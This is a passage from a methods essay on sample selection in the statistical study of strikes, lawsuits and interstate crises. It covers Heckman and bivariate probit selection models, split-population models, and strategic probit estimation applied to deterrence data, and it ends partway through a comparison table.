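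Cramton and Tracy explain this by the wage in the old contract, which workers continue to receive during a holdout. After inflation has eroded that wage, a holdout is less attractive and the union is more likely to strike. Someone who counted only strikes might conclude that unions had become more aggressive or less certain about profits, when they had only switched from holdouts to strikes. Even a count of all disputes would be a poor measure of uncertainty. In their later survey, *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (2002), Cramton and Tracy note that their model predicts a dispute in at least half of all negotiations, however little uncertainty there is. As uncertainty shrinks, disputes become very short but do not disappear, so their length is a better guide to uncertainty than their number.

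### Disputes without a court

The 50% prediction is harder to apply to wars or failed business deals than the other results, because it depends on a judge who applies a standard both sides know and declares one of them the winner. Wars can end in partial gains, and how hard each side fights affects who wins. The more general point, that breakdowns are unlikely to be typical disputes, doesn't depend on a court. But the litigation models give different predictions about how breakdowns differ from settled disputes, so a researcher can't correct for selection by assuming that failed negotiations were the closest cases, or the ones in which one side was strongest. She needs evidence about what each side knew and which side could make the final offer.

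The malpractice study suggests one way to get such evidence. Historians could rate each side's position in both settled and failed disputes without knowing the outcome, using only documents written before it. This would work less well where the decisive information was private and nobody wrote it down.

Without records of settlements, an outside event can provide a partial test. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected employment discrimination claims to be weaker during recessions, because people who lose their jobs then have more reason to sue. If selection hid every change in the quality of claims, the win rate at trial would have stayed the same, but Klerman and Lee report that it fell. A similar test for wars would need an event that changed which disputes arose without changing how the wars were fought, and such events are rare.

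Holdouts also have an international counterpart, which Kenkel and Schram call hassling. If states shifted from war to hassling, a data set of wars would record the change as peace.

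## Can a statistical correction for sample selection repair the inference?

Researchers often use a selection model when they lack an independent measure of how breakdowns differ from settled disputes. The model has one equation for whether a case enters the data and another for how the case turns out. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages. A survey records wages only for people who have jobs, and people who would earn little may choose not to work.

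Applied to disputes, Heckman's two equations are

y₁* = X₁β₁ + ε₁ (a dispute begins if y₁* is above zero)

y₂ = X₂β₂ + ε₂ (severity, which the researcher sees only if the dispute begins)

The X terms hold what the researcher has measured and the ε terms hold everything else. Let ρ be the correlation between ε₁ and ε₂, and σ the standard deviation of ε₂. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the average severity of the disputes that began is

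E[y₂ | dispute began] = X₂β₂ + ρσλ(X₁β₁), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. The term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, measures the average push that a dispute needed from unmeasured causes to begin. It is 0.29 where 84% of potential disputes begin and 1.53 where 16% do.

Heckman's correction first estimates the entry equation on every case, including those in which no dispute began. It then calculates λ for each dispute that began and adds it to the severity regression as an explanatory variable, whose coefficient estimates ρσ. If ρ is zero, the λ term disappears, and an ordinary regression on the disputes that began gives sound estimates.

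### When the second step is yes or no

Conflict researchers usually want to explain whether a dispute escalated, which is a yes-or-no outcome. For this they use the bivariate probit selection model, which dates from the early 1980s. It treats escalation as a second threshold, so a dispute escalates if X₂β₂ + ε₂ is above zero. Signorino gives the probabilities of the three possible outcomes, with both errors scaled to have a variance of 1:

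Pr(no dispute) = Φ(−X₁β₁)

Pr(dispute, no escalation) = Φ₂(X₁β₁, −X₂β₂, −ρ)

Pr(dispute and escalation) = Φ₂(X₁β₁, X₂β₂, ρ)

Φ₂ is the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below the stated values. The researcher looks for the values of β₁, β₂ and ρ that make the observed record most probable.

Unmeasured resolve is the usual reason to expect a positive ρ, since a resolved government is more likely both to start a dispute and to fight over it. But a taste for conflict or a private belief in victory would also make both steps more likely, so we can't use even an accurate estimate of ρ to distinguish between resolve, aggression and private information. ρ could also be negative, for instance if some leaders make threats to impress voters at home without intending to carry them out.

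To illustrate the correlation's effect, suppose there are 1,000 potential disputes over states with no ally and 1,000 over states with a publicly known alliance. The correlation ρ is 0.5, and the alliance lowers the entry index X₁β₁ from 0 to −1.

| Out of 1,000 potential disputes | Begin | Escalate | Escalation rate | Rate if all 1,000 had begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 500 | 333 | 67% | 50% |
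| Alliance only discourages challenges | 159 | 127 | 80% | 50% |
| Alliance also makes escalation less likely | 159 | 97 | 61% | 31% |

In the second row, the alliance has no effect on what happens inside a dispute, yet in an ordinary probit on the disputes that began, alliances would appear to make escalation more likely. In the third row, the alliance would lower the escalation rate by 19 points if every potential dispute began, but the rate is only 6 points lower in the recorded disputes. A selection model with the correct ρ would recover the true effect in both cases.

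### Reed on the start and escalation of disputes

Reed (2000), in *A Unified Statistical Model of Conflict Onset and Escalation*, applied this model to militarised disputes between states. Earlier statistical work had mostly studied the start of disputes and their escalation to war separately. In analyses of escalation alone, disputes between two democracies looked less likely to become wars. When Reed estimated both steps together, pairs of democracies still had fewer disputes, but joint democracy was no longer clearly associated with escalation. On this reading, whatever keeps democracies at peace with each other works mainly by preventing disputes.

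Losing a clear association is weaker evidence than finding no association, especially because democracies have had few disputes with each other that could have escalated. Brandt and Schneider (2007) also replicate Reed's analysis as their example in *Selection Models and the Study of Politics*, a paper about how such models go wrong. They argue that many applications use nearly the same predictors in both equations, and that this can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about whether there was any selection.

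The definition of escalation matters as well. *Unpacking escalation* (2011) compared several measures and found few relationships that held across them. The main exception was that disputes over territory consistently influenced escalation. Signorino raises a different objection to models that use the pair of states as the unit. The two governments choose separately, and he notes that nobody had proved that their choices add up to one linear equation for the pair.

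### Why the data may not reveal the correlation

Suppose a researcher has the counts from the first two rows of the table but doesn't know ρ. She can fit those counts perfectly with very different values of ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Escalation rate if all had begun, no alliance | Escalation rate if all had begun, alliance | Conclusion about alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 80% | They make escalation more likely |
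| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | They have no effect on escalation |
| 1 | 33% | 13% | They make escalation less likely |

If ρ is 0, the disputes that never began would have escalated as often as those that did begin. If ρ is 1, the same unmeasured cause determines both steps, and none of the disputes that never began would have escalated. The model has five unknowns, two in each equation plus ρ, but the counts provide only four independent numbers. Collecting ten times as many disputes would make those four numbers more precise but would not make the conclusion any more certain.

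When the explanatory variables take many values, the regression can in principle separate their direct effects from λ, because the model assumes that those effects are linear and λ is a curve. But most pairs of states have no dispute in a given year, and λ is almost straight where disputes are rare. As the entry index rises from −2.5 to −1.5, which raises the chance of a dispute from 0.6% to 6.7%, λ falls by 0.88 and is never much more than 0.007 away from a straight line. The estimate of ρ then depends on a bend that is less than 1% of that fall, and the bend has that shape only if the errors are normal.

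Without an assumption about the shape of the error distribution, a sample selection model has no unique solution unless some variable affects entry into the sample but not the outcome. For cases without such a variable, Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, show how to calculate the whole range of effects compatible with the data when the errors are independent of the explanatory variables but their distribution is unknown. This range can be much narrower than the one from an earlier method that assumes less. If it includes zero, the researcher at least learns that she cannot determine the direction of the effect.

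### A variable that affects entry alone

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some variable affects whether a case enters the data but does not directly affect what happens afterwards. Court filing fees are a plausible example. A higher fee discourages people from suing, but once the plaintiff has paid it, she has spent the same amount whether she settles or goes to trial.

Suppose a court raised its fee on randomly chosen days, and the share of potential plaintiffs who sued fell from 50% to 16%. If the unmeasured causes of suing were unrelated to the causes of going to trial, the trial rate would be the same on both kinds of day. Suppose instead that ρ were 0.5 and that half of all cases would go to trial if everyone sued. The trial rate would then rise from 67% to 80% on days with the higher fee, as in the alliance example. This time the researcher can attribute the rise to the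 kind of plaintiff who sues despite the higher fee, because she has reason to rule out a direct effect of the fee on going to trial. That reason would be weaker if plaintiffs could recover the fee in a settlement.

Such a variable is hard to find for wars. Military strength, distance, alliances and the value of the territory all influence whether a government makes a threat, largely because they influence what would happen if it had to fight. *The Severity of Interstate Disputes* (Sweeney 2003) included alliances in the equation for whether a dispute began but left them out of the equation for its severity. But allies may well restrain themselves once a dispute has begun. If so, the model would count some of that restraint as a selection effect, which would also bias the other coefficients.

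Sartori (2003), in *An Estimator for Some Binary-Outcome Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions*, points out that game theory often predicts the same causes at both steps. She thinks it is a mistake to strengthen the model by adding a variable that theory does not justify. Her estimator instead assumes that the unmeasured influence on a case is the same at both steps, as in the last row of the table above. This may be reasonable when one government makes two similar decisions in quick succession, but it is harder to defend when a challenger decides whether to start a dispute and a defender decides whether to resist.

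The answer to a substantive question can depend on whether researchers accept these assumptions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that countries accepting a treaty commitment not to restrict foreign payments were largely those already inclined to comply. Using a selection estimator, she found that the treaty itself had less effect than Beth Simmons had reported in 2000. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply to von Stein, disputed the estimator's strong distributional assumptions and attributed most of the gap between the two estimates to how each model was specified, and little to selection bias. It instead used matching, which compares treaty members with non-members that look similar on recorded characteristics, and found effects close to Simmons's. Matching avoids the assumption that errors are normally distributed, but it cannot balance the two groups on an unrecorded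 inclination to comply, which was von Stein's concern.

### What a sample of failures leaves out

Someone who has records of crises and none of the disputes that never became crises would see the 333 escalations among 500 cases and the 127 among 159. The totals of 1,000 would be missing. She could still write down the probability of escalation given that a dispute began,

Φ₂(X₁β₁, X₂β₂, ρ) / Φ(X₁β₁)

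and try to estimate everything from it. But with one yes-or-no explanatory variable she would have two numbers for the same five unknowns. A failure-only sample contains even less, namely 333 breakdowns in one group and 127 in the other. Every case in it has the same outcome, so there is no escalation equation to estimate, corrected or not. An exclusion restriction wouldn't help, because its effect on entry is visible only to someone who also has the cases that stayed out.

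If she did have the totals, she could compare how often potential disputes escalated with and without an alliance, even without knowing ρ. Of 1,000 potential disputes, 333 escalated without an alliance and 127 with one, so alliances went with 62% fewer escalations overall. The two-part model takes this approach, estimating how often disputes begin and, without the λ term, how they end once begun, then combining the two results. It treats the severity of a dispute that never began as zero, whereas Heckman's model treats it as missing. The two-part model suits someone who wants to know how much fighting occurs, and Heckman's suits someone who wants to know how an avoided dispute would have gone.

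Even a complete list of potential disputes is the product of earlier choices. Signorino observes that one can always go back another step, to the decisions that created the dispute, so "history is one grand selection model". He doesn't think this makes statistics useless. The size of the bias depends on how strongly the unmeasured causes of successive decisions are correlated, and he expects distant decisions to matter little because people rarely plan more than a few moves ahead.

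### A simulated world in which arming prevents war

Researchers can't check a correction against real wars because nobody knows the true effects. Arena and Joyce (2015), in *Challenges to Inference in the Study of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore simulated data for which they knew the true effects. In their model of crisis bargaining, the target of a demand can generally prevent war by arming. The model perfectly described the simulated states that were bargaining, but most pairs of states were not. A researcher analyzing the data would not be able to see which pairs were bargaining, although some variables she could see might serve as rough proxies.

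A simple analysis of these data found that war was more common when the target had armed. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 are bargaining. Targets arm in 800 of these, and war follows in 5% of the pairs with an armed target and 50% of the pairs without one. In the other 9,000 pairs, 900 potential targets arm for unrelated reasons and no war is possible.

| Pairs of states | War rate, armed | War rate, unarmed |
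|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 40 of 800, or 5% | 100 of 200, or 50% |
| Not bargaining | 0 of 900 | 0 of 8,100 |
| All, as the researcher sees them | 40 of 1,700, or 2.4% | 100 of 8,300, or 1.2% |

Arming cuts the risk of war by nine-tenths wherever there is a risk, but comparing all armed and unarmed pairs of states makes it appear to double the risk. States arm mainly when they have something to fear, and the unarmed group consists almost entirely of pairs with nothing to fight about. This error comes from including too many peaceful cases, so adding every non-event to a set of wars can replace the old error with a new one.

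Arena and Joyce tried three remedies, and matching did poorly. In the invented example, suppose 3,000 of the pairs are neighbours and 600 of those are bargaining, with the same rates of arming and war as before. Among neighbours, the war rate is 3.3% for armed targets and 2.6% for unarmed ones. Among the remaining pairs, it is 1.6% and 0.7%. Matching on shared borders still gives the wrong sign because sharing a border is too weak a predictor of bargaining. A much better proxy could correct the sign, but a researcher wouldn't know how good her proxy was.

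Instrumental variables showed some promise. An instrument is something that changes whether targets arm, is unrelated to whether they are bargaining, and affects war only through arming. Suppose weapons are cheap for a randomly chosen half of the pairs. Targets that are bargaining arm 88% of the time when weapons are cheap and 72% when they are expensive, while targets that are not bargaining arm 12% and 8% of the time. The half with cheap weapons has 980 armed targets and 52 wars, and the other half has 720 armed targets and 88 wars. That is a difference of 260 more armed targets and 36 fewer wars, or about 14 fewer wars per 100 additional armed targets. This estimate has the right sign, but it understates the effect of arming in a crisis, where 100 more armed targets would prevent 45 wars, because most of the states that responded to the price were not in a crisis and had no war to prevent.

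The remaining remedy, statistical backwards induction, also showed some promise. It estimates the last decision in a crisis first and uses the predicted choices to estimate the decisions before it. The simulation favoured this method because the bargaining states followed a known game exactly. Instruments are also harder to find in real data than in a simulation, for much the same reason that exclusion restrictions are.

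### Estimating who was ever at risk

Instead of choosing a risk set by a fixed rule, such as all neighbours and major powers, a researcher can try to estimate it. A split-population model assumes that peaceful cases are a mixture. Some pairs could have fought and didn't, while others had no prospect of fighting. The probability of conflict is then

Pr(conflict) = Pr(at risk) × Pr(conflict | at risk)

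Unlike in Heckman's model, the researcher doesn't observe who entered. She sees conflicts, and has to use the measured characteristics of the peaceful pairs to infer how likely each was to be at risk.

Clark and Regan (2003), in *Opportunities to Fight*, took the method from economics to study opportunity, which scholars of war agree is important but find hard to measure. Their model treats two states' opportunity to fight as a hidden variable and estimates it together with their willingness to fight. Xiang (2010), in *Relevance as a Latent Variable in Dyadic Analysis of Conflict*, similarly treated whether two states matter enough to each other to have a conflict as a hidden variable. He found that conflict first rose and then fell as trade increased. A split-population model can explain this if trade gives states something to quarrel about and also gives them more to lose by quarreling.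 Bagozzi and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Two Types of Peace*, combined the approach with an ordered probit, which handles outcomes ranked by severity.

These models have an identification problem of their own. In the invented data, 140 wars among 10,000 pairs could mean that 1,000 pairs were at risk and 14% of them fought, or that every pair was at risk and 1.4% fought. Records over time can help separate the two possibilities. At constant yearly rates, if only 1,000 pairs were at risk, about 950 would have fought at least once after twenty years, and few pairs would fight for the first time after that. If all 10,000 were at risk, about 2,460 would have fought, and many more would still be fighting for the first time each year.

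But a fall in the number of first wars doesn't prove that the remaining pairs were never at risk. The more dangerous pairs may have fought first, leaving pairs whose risk is low, as with the strikes that seemed to become harder to settle. The model also needs an assumption about how the two steps are related, and many versions treat the unmeasured causes of being at risk and of fighting as independent. Heckman's correction was designed to relax that assumption. Xiang estimated the correlation between these unmeasured causes at .083, too small to distinguish from zero. That is reassuring for those data, but the estimate came from a model in which neither being at risk nor its unmeasured causes could be observed.

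## What do statistical models built from the game itself recover?

Selection and split-population models add up a dispute's measured characteristics to predict whether it begins. A government that thinks ahead also considers how its opponent will respond, so the same fact about the opponent can deter one challenger and attract another. Strategic-choice models account for this with equations derived from a game in which each party's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

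### Turning a deterrence game into a statistical model

Signorino uses a two-move game in which an attacker either attacks or leaves the status quo in place. If it attacks, the defender either resists, which means war, or capitulates. Let S, K and W be the attacker's payoffs from the status quo, capitulation and war, and let v be the defender's payoff from war minus its payoff from capitulating. A researcher can predict these values from measured characteristics such as troop numbers. Other influences on each side's choice are private, and the model treats them as two independent, normally distributed errors, each with a variance of 1.

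The defender resists if v plus its error is above zero. The chance of this is

p = Φ(v)

where Φ is again the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. The attacker can't see the defender's error, but it can work out p. It expects an attack to bring W with probability p and K otherwise, so

Pr(attack) = Φ[pW + (1 − p)K − S]

The probabilities of the three outcomes follow by multiplication:

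Pr(status quo) = 1 − Pr(attack)

Pr(capitulation) = Pr(attack) × (1 − p)

Pr(war) = Pr(attack) × p

This is the strategic probit model. The researcher writes each payoff as a weighted sum of measured characteristics and chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. In this model, a fact about the defender changes p, which determines how much W and K each count in the attacker's decision, whereas in the bivariate probit selection model it could only add to or subtract from the attacker's inclination to attack.

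Suppose the attacker values the status quo at 0, capitulation at 1 and war at −1. The chance of an attack is then Φ(1 − 2p).

| Defender's net value for war (v) | Resists if attacked | Status quo | Capitulation | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 25% | 63% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 84% | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| 2 | 98% | 83% | under 1% | 17% |

As v rises, defenders become more likely to resist and attackers less likely to attack, and the chance of war first rises and then falls. Between v = −1 and v = 0, attacks remain fairly common and defenders resist many more of them. War is most likely, at just over 25%, when v is about 0.17. Above that, the drop in attacks outweighs the extra resistance.

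A regression that gives the defender's resolve a single coefficient can't reproduce this pattern. A straight line through the four war rates rises by only one percentage point for each unit of v, so resolve would seem to make almost no difference. Resolve would appear to double the risk of war to a researcher with cases from the first two rows, and to reduce it to a researcher with cases from the last two. The two researchers might suspect that they had studied different kinds of states, although the attackers' payoffs are the same in every row.

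The example also shows what a researcher loses when the peaceful cases are missing. If she has only the cases with an attack, she can still estimate v with an ordinary probit if the two errors are independent, because the share of defenders who resisted varies across those cases (16%, 50%, 84% and 98%). She can't estimate the attacker's payoffs, because every attacker in her data attacked. If she has only the wars, she can't estimate either side's payoffs.

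### What an ordinary regression omits

Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, simulated data from a simple crisis game and analysed them with an ordinary logit. The estimates led to wrong conclusions about the variables' effects, and the predicted probabilities could be far from the true ones. Signorino also turned Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman's well-known game-theoretic account of war into a statistical model. The historical record supported it modestly at best.

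The 1999 simulation demonstrated the error without explaining when it would be large. Signorino and Yilmaz, in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models* (2003), traced it to omitted variables. Their argument is easy to follow in the example's notation. When v is near zero, p is roughly ½ + 0.4v. Substituting this into the attacker's calculation gives

pW + (1 − p)K − S ≈ ½W + ½K − S + 0.4v(W − K)

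An ordinary regression includes W, K and v as separate terms and omits the products of v with W and with K. It therefore estimates a single coefficient on v, although the effect of v is 0.4(W − K), which differs from one attacker to another. A more resolved defender makes an attack less attractive to an attacker that prefers capitulation to war, for which W − K is negative, and more attractive to one that prefers war. Collecting more cases doesn't reduce this error, because the equation still omits the same terms.

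Signorino and Yilmaz simulated 2,000 data sets of 2,000 cases each. One variable affected each of three payoffs: the attacker's from capitulation, the attacker's from war, and the defender's from war. They drew each variable evenly from −2 to 2 and set its true coefficient to 1. The strategic model recovered all three coefficients on average. Logit estimated 0.49 for each of the attacker's two variables, about what the ½ in the formula implies, and 0.000 for the defender's. A researcher using logit would have concluded that the attackers didn't care whether the defender would fight, although all of them had taken it into account. When they widened the range of payoffs, logit's predicted probability of an attack was sometimes off by more than 40 percentage points.

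The zero depends on half of the simulated attackers preferring war to the defender's capitulation. This is unusual, since few governments would rather fight for something than be given it. If most attackers preferred capitulation, logit would give a negative coefficient, correctly showing that resolve deters most of them from attacking. Signorino and Yilmaz describe a result of this kind as the opposite of the true effect, but it is opposite only to the variable's effect on the defender's own payoff.

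Ordinary regression has more trouble when the outcome is war, because the rise and fall in the table occur even though the attacker prefers capitulation in every row. Signorino and Yilmaz also derived the equation that studies of pairs of states would need if each pair were playing this game. It includes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the two sides' payoffs, which is very different from the weighted sums those studies use.

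A researcher could add the missing products and powers to an ordinary regression, but their number grows quickly. With six explanatory variables, she would have to estimate 7 coefficients without these terms, 28 with all squares and products of two variables, and 84 with all third-order terms as well. Even if the resulting curve fitted well, she could not tell which payoffs had produced it.

### Which omission does more harm?

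Strategic probit assumes that the two sides' errors are independent, so it leaves out hidden causes that influence both steps, which the bivariate probit selection model was designed to handle. In 2002 Signorino combined the two models in one that includes the attacker's expectations and lets the errors be correlated.

When the two governments' private information is correlated, the attacker can use its own to make a better guess about the defender's. If both have secret reports on the same stretch of border, for example, the attacker's estimate of p depends on what its own report says, which the researcher doesn't know. For every case in the data, the computer has to find the value of the attacker's error at which the attacker would be indifferent between attacking and not attacking. This takes so long that Signorino asked whether one of the two simpler models would do.

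He used the combined model to generate data and then fitted both simpler models to them. The correlation between the errors was 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and the variance of the measured payoffs ranged from one tenth to ten times the errors' variance. For each of the fifteen settings, he generated 500 data sets of 2,000 cases. He then compared the outcome probabilities each model predicted with the true ones at 125,000 combinations of the explanatory variables.

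Strategic probit usually came closer. Bivariate probit did clearly better only when the errors varied ten times as much as the measured payoffs, meaning the states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences. An attacker then can't tell a firm defender from a soft one, so its estimate of p stays near one half and the strategic part of the model has little to explain. When the errors varied three times as much as the payoffs, strategic probit was not much worse. At the other three ratios it did better at every level of correlation, and its worst results were better than bivariate probit's.

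In the simulation, bivariate probit also underestimated the correlation between the errors when the measured payoffs mattered a good deal, and its estimates varied widely from one data set to the next. A researcher who fits this model to strategic behaviour and finds a correlation near zero therefore can't safely conclude that there was no selection on hidden causes.

Signorino admits that the comparison could seem to favour strategic probit, because strategic probit is a special case of the model that generated the data. He argues that most theories of international conflict assume strategic behaviour, so researchers who hold such a theory should prefer a model that includes it. This is reasonable, but the simulation supplied the correct game and 2,000 cases, and real crisis data offer neither.

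### The 58 crises again

Signorino and Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* fits the two-move game to Huth and Russett's 58 crises. Here, attacking means attacking the protégé, and resisting means fighting for it. Their version attaches the private information to the outcomes instead of the actions, which changes how the model scales the errors but not how the attacker reasons.

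By their estimates, defenders were more willing to fight if they had nuclear weapons, a favourable balance of troops, an alliance with the protégé, more trade with it or a democratic government. They were less willing if they had supplied the protégé with more arms, which is consistent with the weak correlation Fearon had found in the same data. Attackers valued war less when the defender had nuclear weapons or when the balance of troops available immediately or at short notice favoured the defender's side.

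The chance of war also rises and falls in these results. Signorino and Tarar calculated what would happen in three hypothetical crises without alliances.

| Strength of defender and protégé relative to attacker | Attacker deterred | War | War if the defender had nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with few other deterrents | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Three-quarters, with slightly closer trade and arms ties | 0% | 96% | 76% |
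| One and a quarter times, with much closer ties | 76% | 24% | 0% |

In the first row, the defender would almost certainly give up the protégé. A somewhat stronger defender would fight but would not be strong enough to deter the attacker, so strengthening the defender would turn a surrender into a war. Greater strength keeps the peace only in the third row. Similarly, nuclear weapons raise the chance of war in the first row and lower it in the other two.

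Signorino and Tarar illustrate the model with two Soviet–Japanese border crises in which almost all the recorded variables had the same values. In 1937 Japan matched the Soviet troops at the front, and the Soviet Union withdrew. In 1938 Japan had half as many troops there as the Soviet Union, which did not back down, and the two sides fought. Using estimates from the other 56 crises, the model predicted that deterrence would almost certainly succeed in 1937 and gave war a 97% chance in 1938. This is a harder test than fitting crises used in the estimation. But by 1938 Japan was also tied down in a war with China and, on some accounts, was limiting its forces to avoid a wider war. The troop ratio may partly reflect that reluctance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of troops at the front.

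Over the whole data set, the model correctly classified 56 of the 58 attackers' decisions and 54 of the 58 outcomes. Guessing "no attack" every time would have been right in 34 of the 58 crises.

One of the puzzles in the earlier studies remained. An alliance made the defender more willing to fight, as expected, but it also appeared to make the attacker value war more. Signorino and Tarar suggest that this may be the selection effect Fearon described. They acknowledge that their game begins after the threat and counterthreat, so it doesn't include the decision to enter the crisis. Modelling that decision would require a major effort to collect many more observations.

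The model therefore corrects for what the attacker anticipates during the crisis, but not for what it anticipated when deciding to enter the crisis. In the entry example, the challengers who fought firm defenders valued war more than those who fought soft ones only because less determined challengers had stayed out. In a strategic model that started at the crisis, this difference would appear as a difference in the attackers' own payoffs, and the effect of general deterrence could look like aggression.

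### Can 58 crises support the model?

The model has 21 coefficients. Nine of them describe the defender's choice, which Signorino and Tarar could observe only in the 24 crises that led to an attack. They also compared four versions of the model, reported the best-fitting one and dropped the variables that were not statistically significant. Selecting a model this way improves its fit to the cases studied, whether or not it makes the model more accurate.

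Some of the estimates are implausibly large. The coefficient on the calendar year is −0.35, so the attacker's value for the status quo falls by about 34 units between 1885 and 1983, all else equal. In this model, a difference of four or five units is enough to make a decision almost certain.

Crisman-Cox, Gasparyan and Signorino (2023) identified separation as a likely reason in *Detecting and Correcting for Separation in Strategic Choice Models*. Separation occurs when some combination of explanatory variables perfectly predicts an outcome in the sample. If every allied defender fought, for example, a larger coefficient on alliances would always fit the data better, so no finite value would be best. The software eventually stops and reports a large number, often without warning. In a game, the error can also spread to the attacker's estimates, because the attacker's calculation uses the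 estimate of the defender's choice.

Four of the five checks they ran on the 58 crises found separation. The original method had put the coefficient for the alliance's effect on the defender at about 13. When they increased it, the fit eventually became better than at 13 and was still improving beyond 20. They then re-estimated the model with a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, on the assumption that enormous effects are rare. In simulations where the true value of the affected coefficient was 4, the original method gave an average estimate of 7.04 and the penalised one gave 4.03.

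| Variable and the payoff it affects | Original method (standard error) | Penalised (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance, attacker's value for war | 12.62 (5.23) | 2.53 (1.37) |
| Alliance, defender's value for war | 13.39 (7.61) | 1.64 (1.59) |
| Nuclear weapons, defender's value for war | 6.64 (2.62) | 2.41 (1.10) |
| Nuclear weapons, attacker's value for war | −9.13 (5.00) | −0.99 (1.47) |
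| Long-term balance of forces, attacker's value for war | 3.35 (1.57) | 0.45 (0.50) |
| Defender matches military moves, attacker's value for the status quo | 17.27 (7.22) | 2.47 (1.04) |

An estimate needs to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. After the correction, the estimate behind the alliance puzzle falls just short of this, although its sign is the same. The other puzzle in the original results was that attackers seemed to value war more when the long-term balance favoured the defender. Signorino and Tarar had suggested that such attackers preferred to fight before their opponent grew stronger, but the penalised estimate is too uncertain to show that there is a pattern to explain.

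The correction also weakens the paper's most striking historical claim, that the United States would almost certainly have surrendered Berlin during the 1948 blockade if it had had no nuclear weapons. The original model's near-certainty rests on the inflated coefficients. The penalised estimates still suggest that nuclear-armed defenders are more willing to fight, but they no longer clearly show that attackers value war less against such defenders. The result for defenders also depends on the method. In a penalised version of statistical backwards induction, the coefficient falls to 0.13 with a standard error of 1.74.

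Crisman-Cox and colleagues note that many of the original findings may still be true. There are too few data to establish them, and the penalty partly makes up for this with an assumption from outside the data. The 93% and 96% success rates are weak evidence for the theory, because a flexible model can predict some outcomes perfectly by chance, and rates this high may result from having too few cases.

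### When a threat carries information

In the two-move game, the defender has nothing to learn because it chooses after the attack. In most crises, the challenger makes a threat first and decides later whether to carry it out, so the defender can learn something about the challenger from the threat.

In the entry example, every potential challenger took on the softer defenders, so those defenders learned nothing from a threat and should still have put the chance that the challenger would fight at two-thirds. Only challengers who would fight took on the firmer defenders, so those defenders should have been certain that a challenger who threatened them would fight. A statistical model that kept the defender's belief at two-thirds in both situations would misrepresent the defender's reasons for resisting or giving way.

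In *Revealing Preferences* (2003), Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz derived a statistical model from a crisis game of this kind. Both sides have private information about their payoffs, and the target revises its beliefs about the challenger after receiving a threat. The calculation is circular because the challenger's decision to threaten depends on how likely the target is to resist, which depends on what the target infers from the threat. For each set of payoffs, the researcher has to find probabilities that are consistent with one another.

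Lewis and Schultz also discuss which payoffs researchers can recover from data. Only differences between payoffs affect a choice, so adding the same amount to all of one side's payoffs changes nothing the researcher can observe. Signorino and Tarar explain that a variable therefore can't appear in all of an actor's payoffs. The researcher has to use theory to decide where it belongs. For instance, Signorino and Tarar put the defender's conduct during the crisis in the attacker's value for the status quo, because Huth had argued that firm but unprovocative behaviour lets an attacker back down without losing face.

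Learning creates a further difficulty because some payoffs may be consistent with more than one set of beliefs and choices. Targets resist more often when they expect bluffs, which can discourage bluffing, and may give way more often when they expect determined challengers, which can encourage it. When more than one set is consistent with the payoffs, the model doesn't assign a single probability to each outcome, so the researcher can't say how well those payoffs fit the data.

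In simulations for *Estimating Signaling Games in International Relations* (2021), Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco found that the usual methods often failed to recover the true payoffs, however large the sample. The methods failed even when the game that generated the data had only one equilibrium, because estimation may involve trying other payoffs that allow several. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco proposed three alternative estimators and applied them to data on economic sanctions. They found that leaders were more likely to threaten sanctions when their audience costs were low or high than when they were moderate, a pattern the usual method missed.

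Leaders who would lose little by backing down might make threats because bluffing carries little risk for them, while leaders who would lose a great deal might make threats because the target would believe them. Two leaders could then make equally many threats for opposite reasons, so counting threats would not show which of them meant to act.

### Does the game have to be in the equations?

Critics of strategic estimation have proposed a simpler method, in which a researcher works out from the game how each variable should affect each choice and then tests those predictions with an ordinary logit or probit. On this view, the theory must be explicit, but the statistical model doesn't have to reproduce the game's structure.

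The deterrence example partly supports the critics. With the payoffs in the table, the theory predicts that a more resolved defender faces fewer attacks and resists a larger share of them. Both relationships go in one direction, so two ordinary probits, one for each decision, should get the signs right. The theory also predicts that war becomes more likely and then less likely as v rises, and a researcher who knew this could add a squared term to her regression for war. Her mistake would be to assume that the effect goes in only one direction without working out what the game implies.

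Signorino and Yilmaz had already considered this argument and accepted it on one condition. Each variable must have an effect in the same direction at every value of the other variables, and the researcher must prove that her theory implies this. The two-move game does not meet this condition even for the decision to attack, because resolve deters attackers who prefer capitulation and attracts those who prefer war. A researcher who is sure that every attacker prefers capitulation can rule out attackers who prefer war, but she must be willing to defend that assumption.

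The better method therefore depends on what she wants to know. A carefully chosen ordinary regression may be enough to show whether resolve deters attacks, and it needs fewer coefficients, which helps in a sample of 58 crises. If she wants to know each side's payoffs, or what would have happened if the defender had been stronger, she needs the game's equations. Both methods depend on having the right game, and would go wrong if, for example, the defender could have responded with limited air strikes but the game allowed only war or capitulation.

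The researcher also has to decide who is uncertain about what. Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*, distinguishes three possibilities. Players may misperceive each other's payoffs or make mistakes carrying out their choices, they may have private information about their own payoffs, or they may know each other's payoffs perfectly while the researcher does not. In strategic models these assumptions lead to different equations, and choosing the wrong one biases the estimates.

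Suppose the attacker in the original example knew whether the defender would resist. It would then enter a war only if it preferred war to the status quo, which happens 16% of the time with a payoff of −1 and an error variance of 1.

| Defender's net value for war (v) | War if the attacker knows only the odds | War if the attacker knows what the defender will do |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 3% |
| 0 | 25% | 8% |
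| 1 | 21% | 13% |
| 2 | 17% | 16% |

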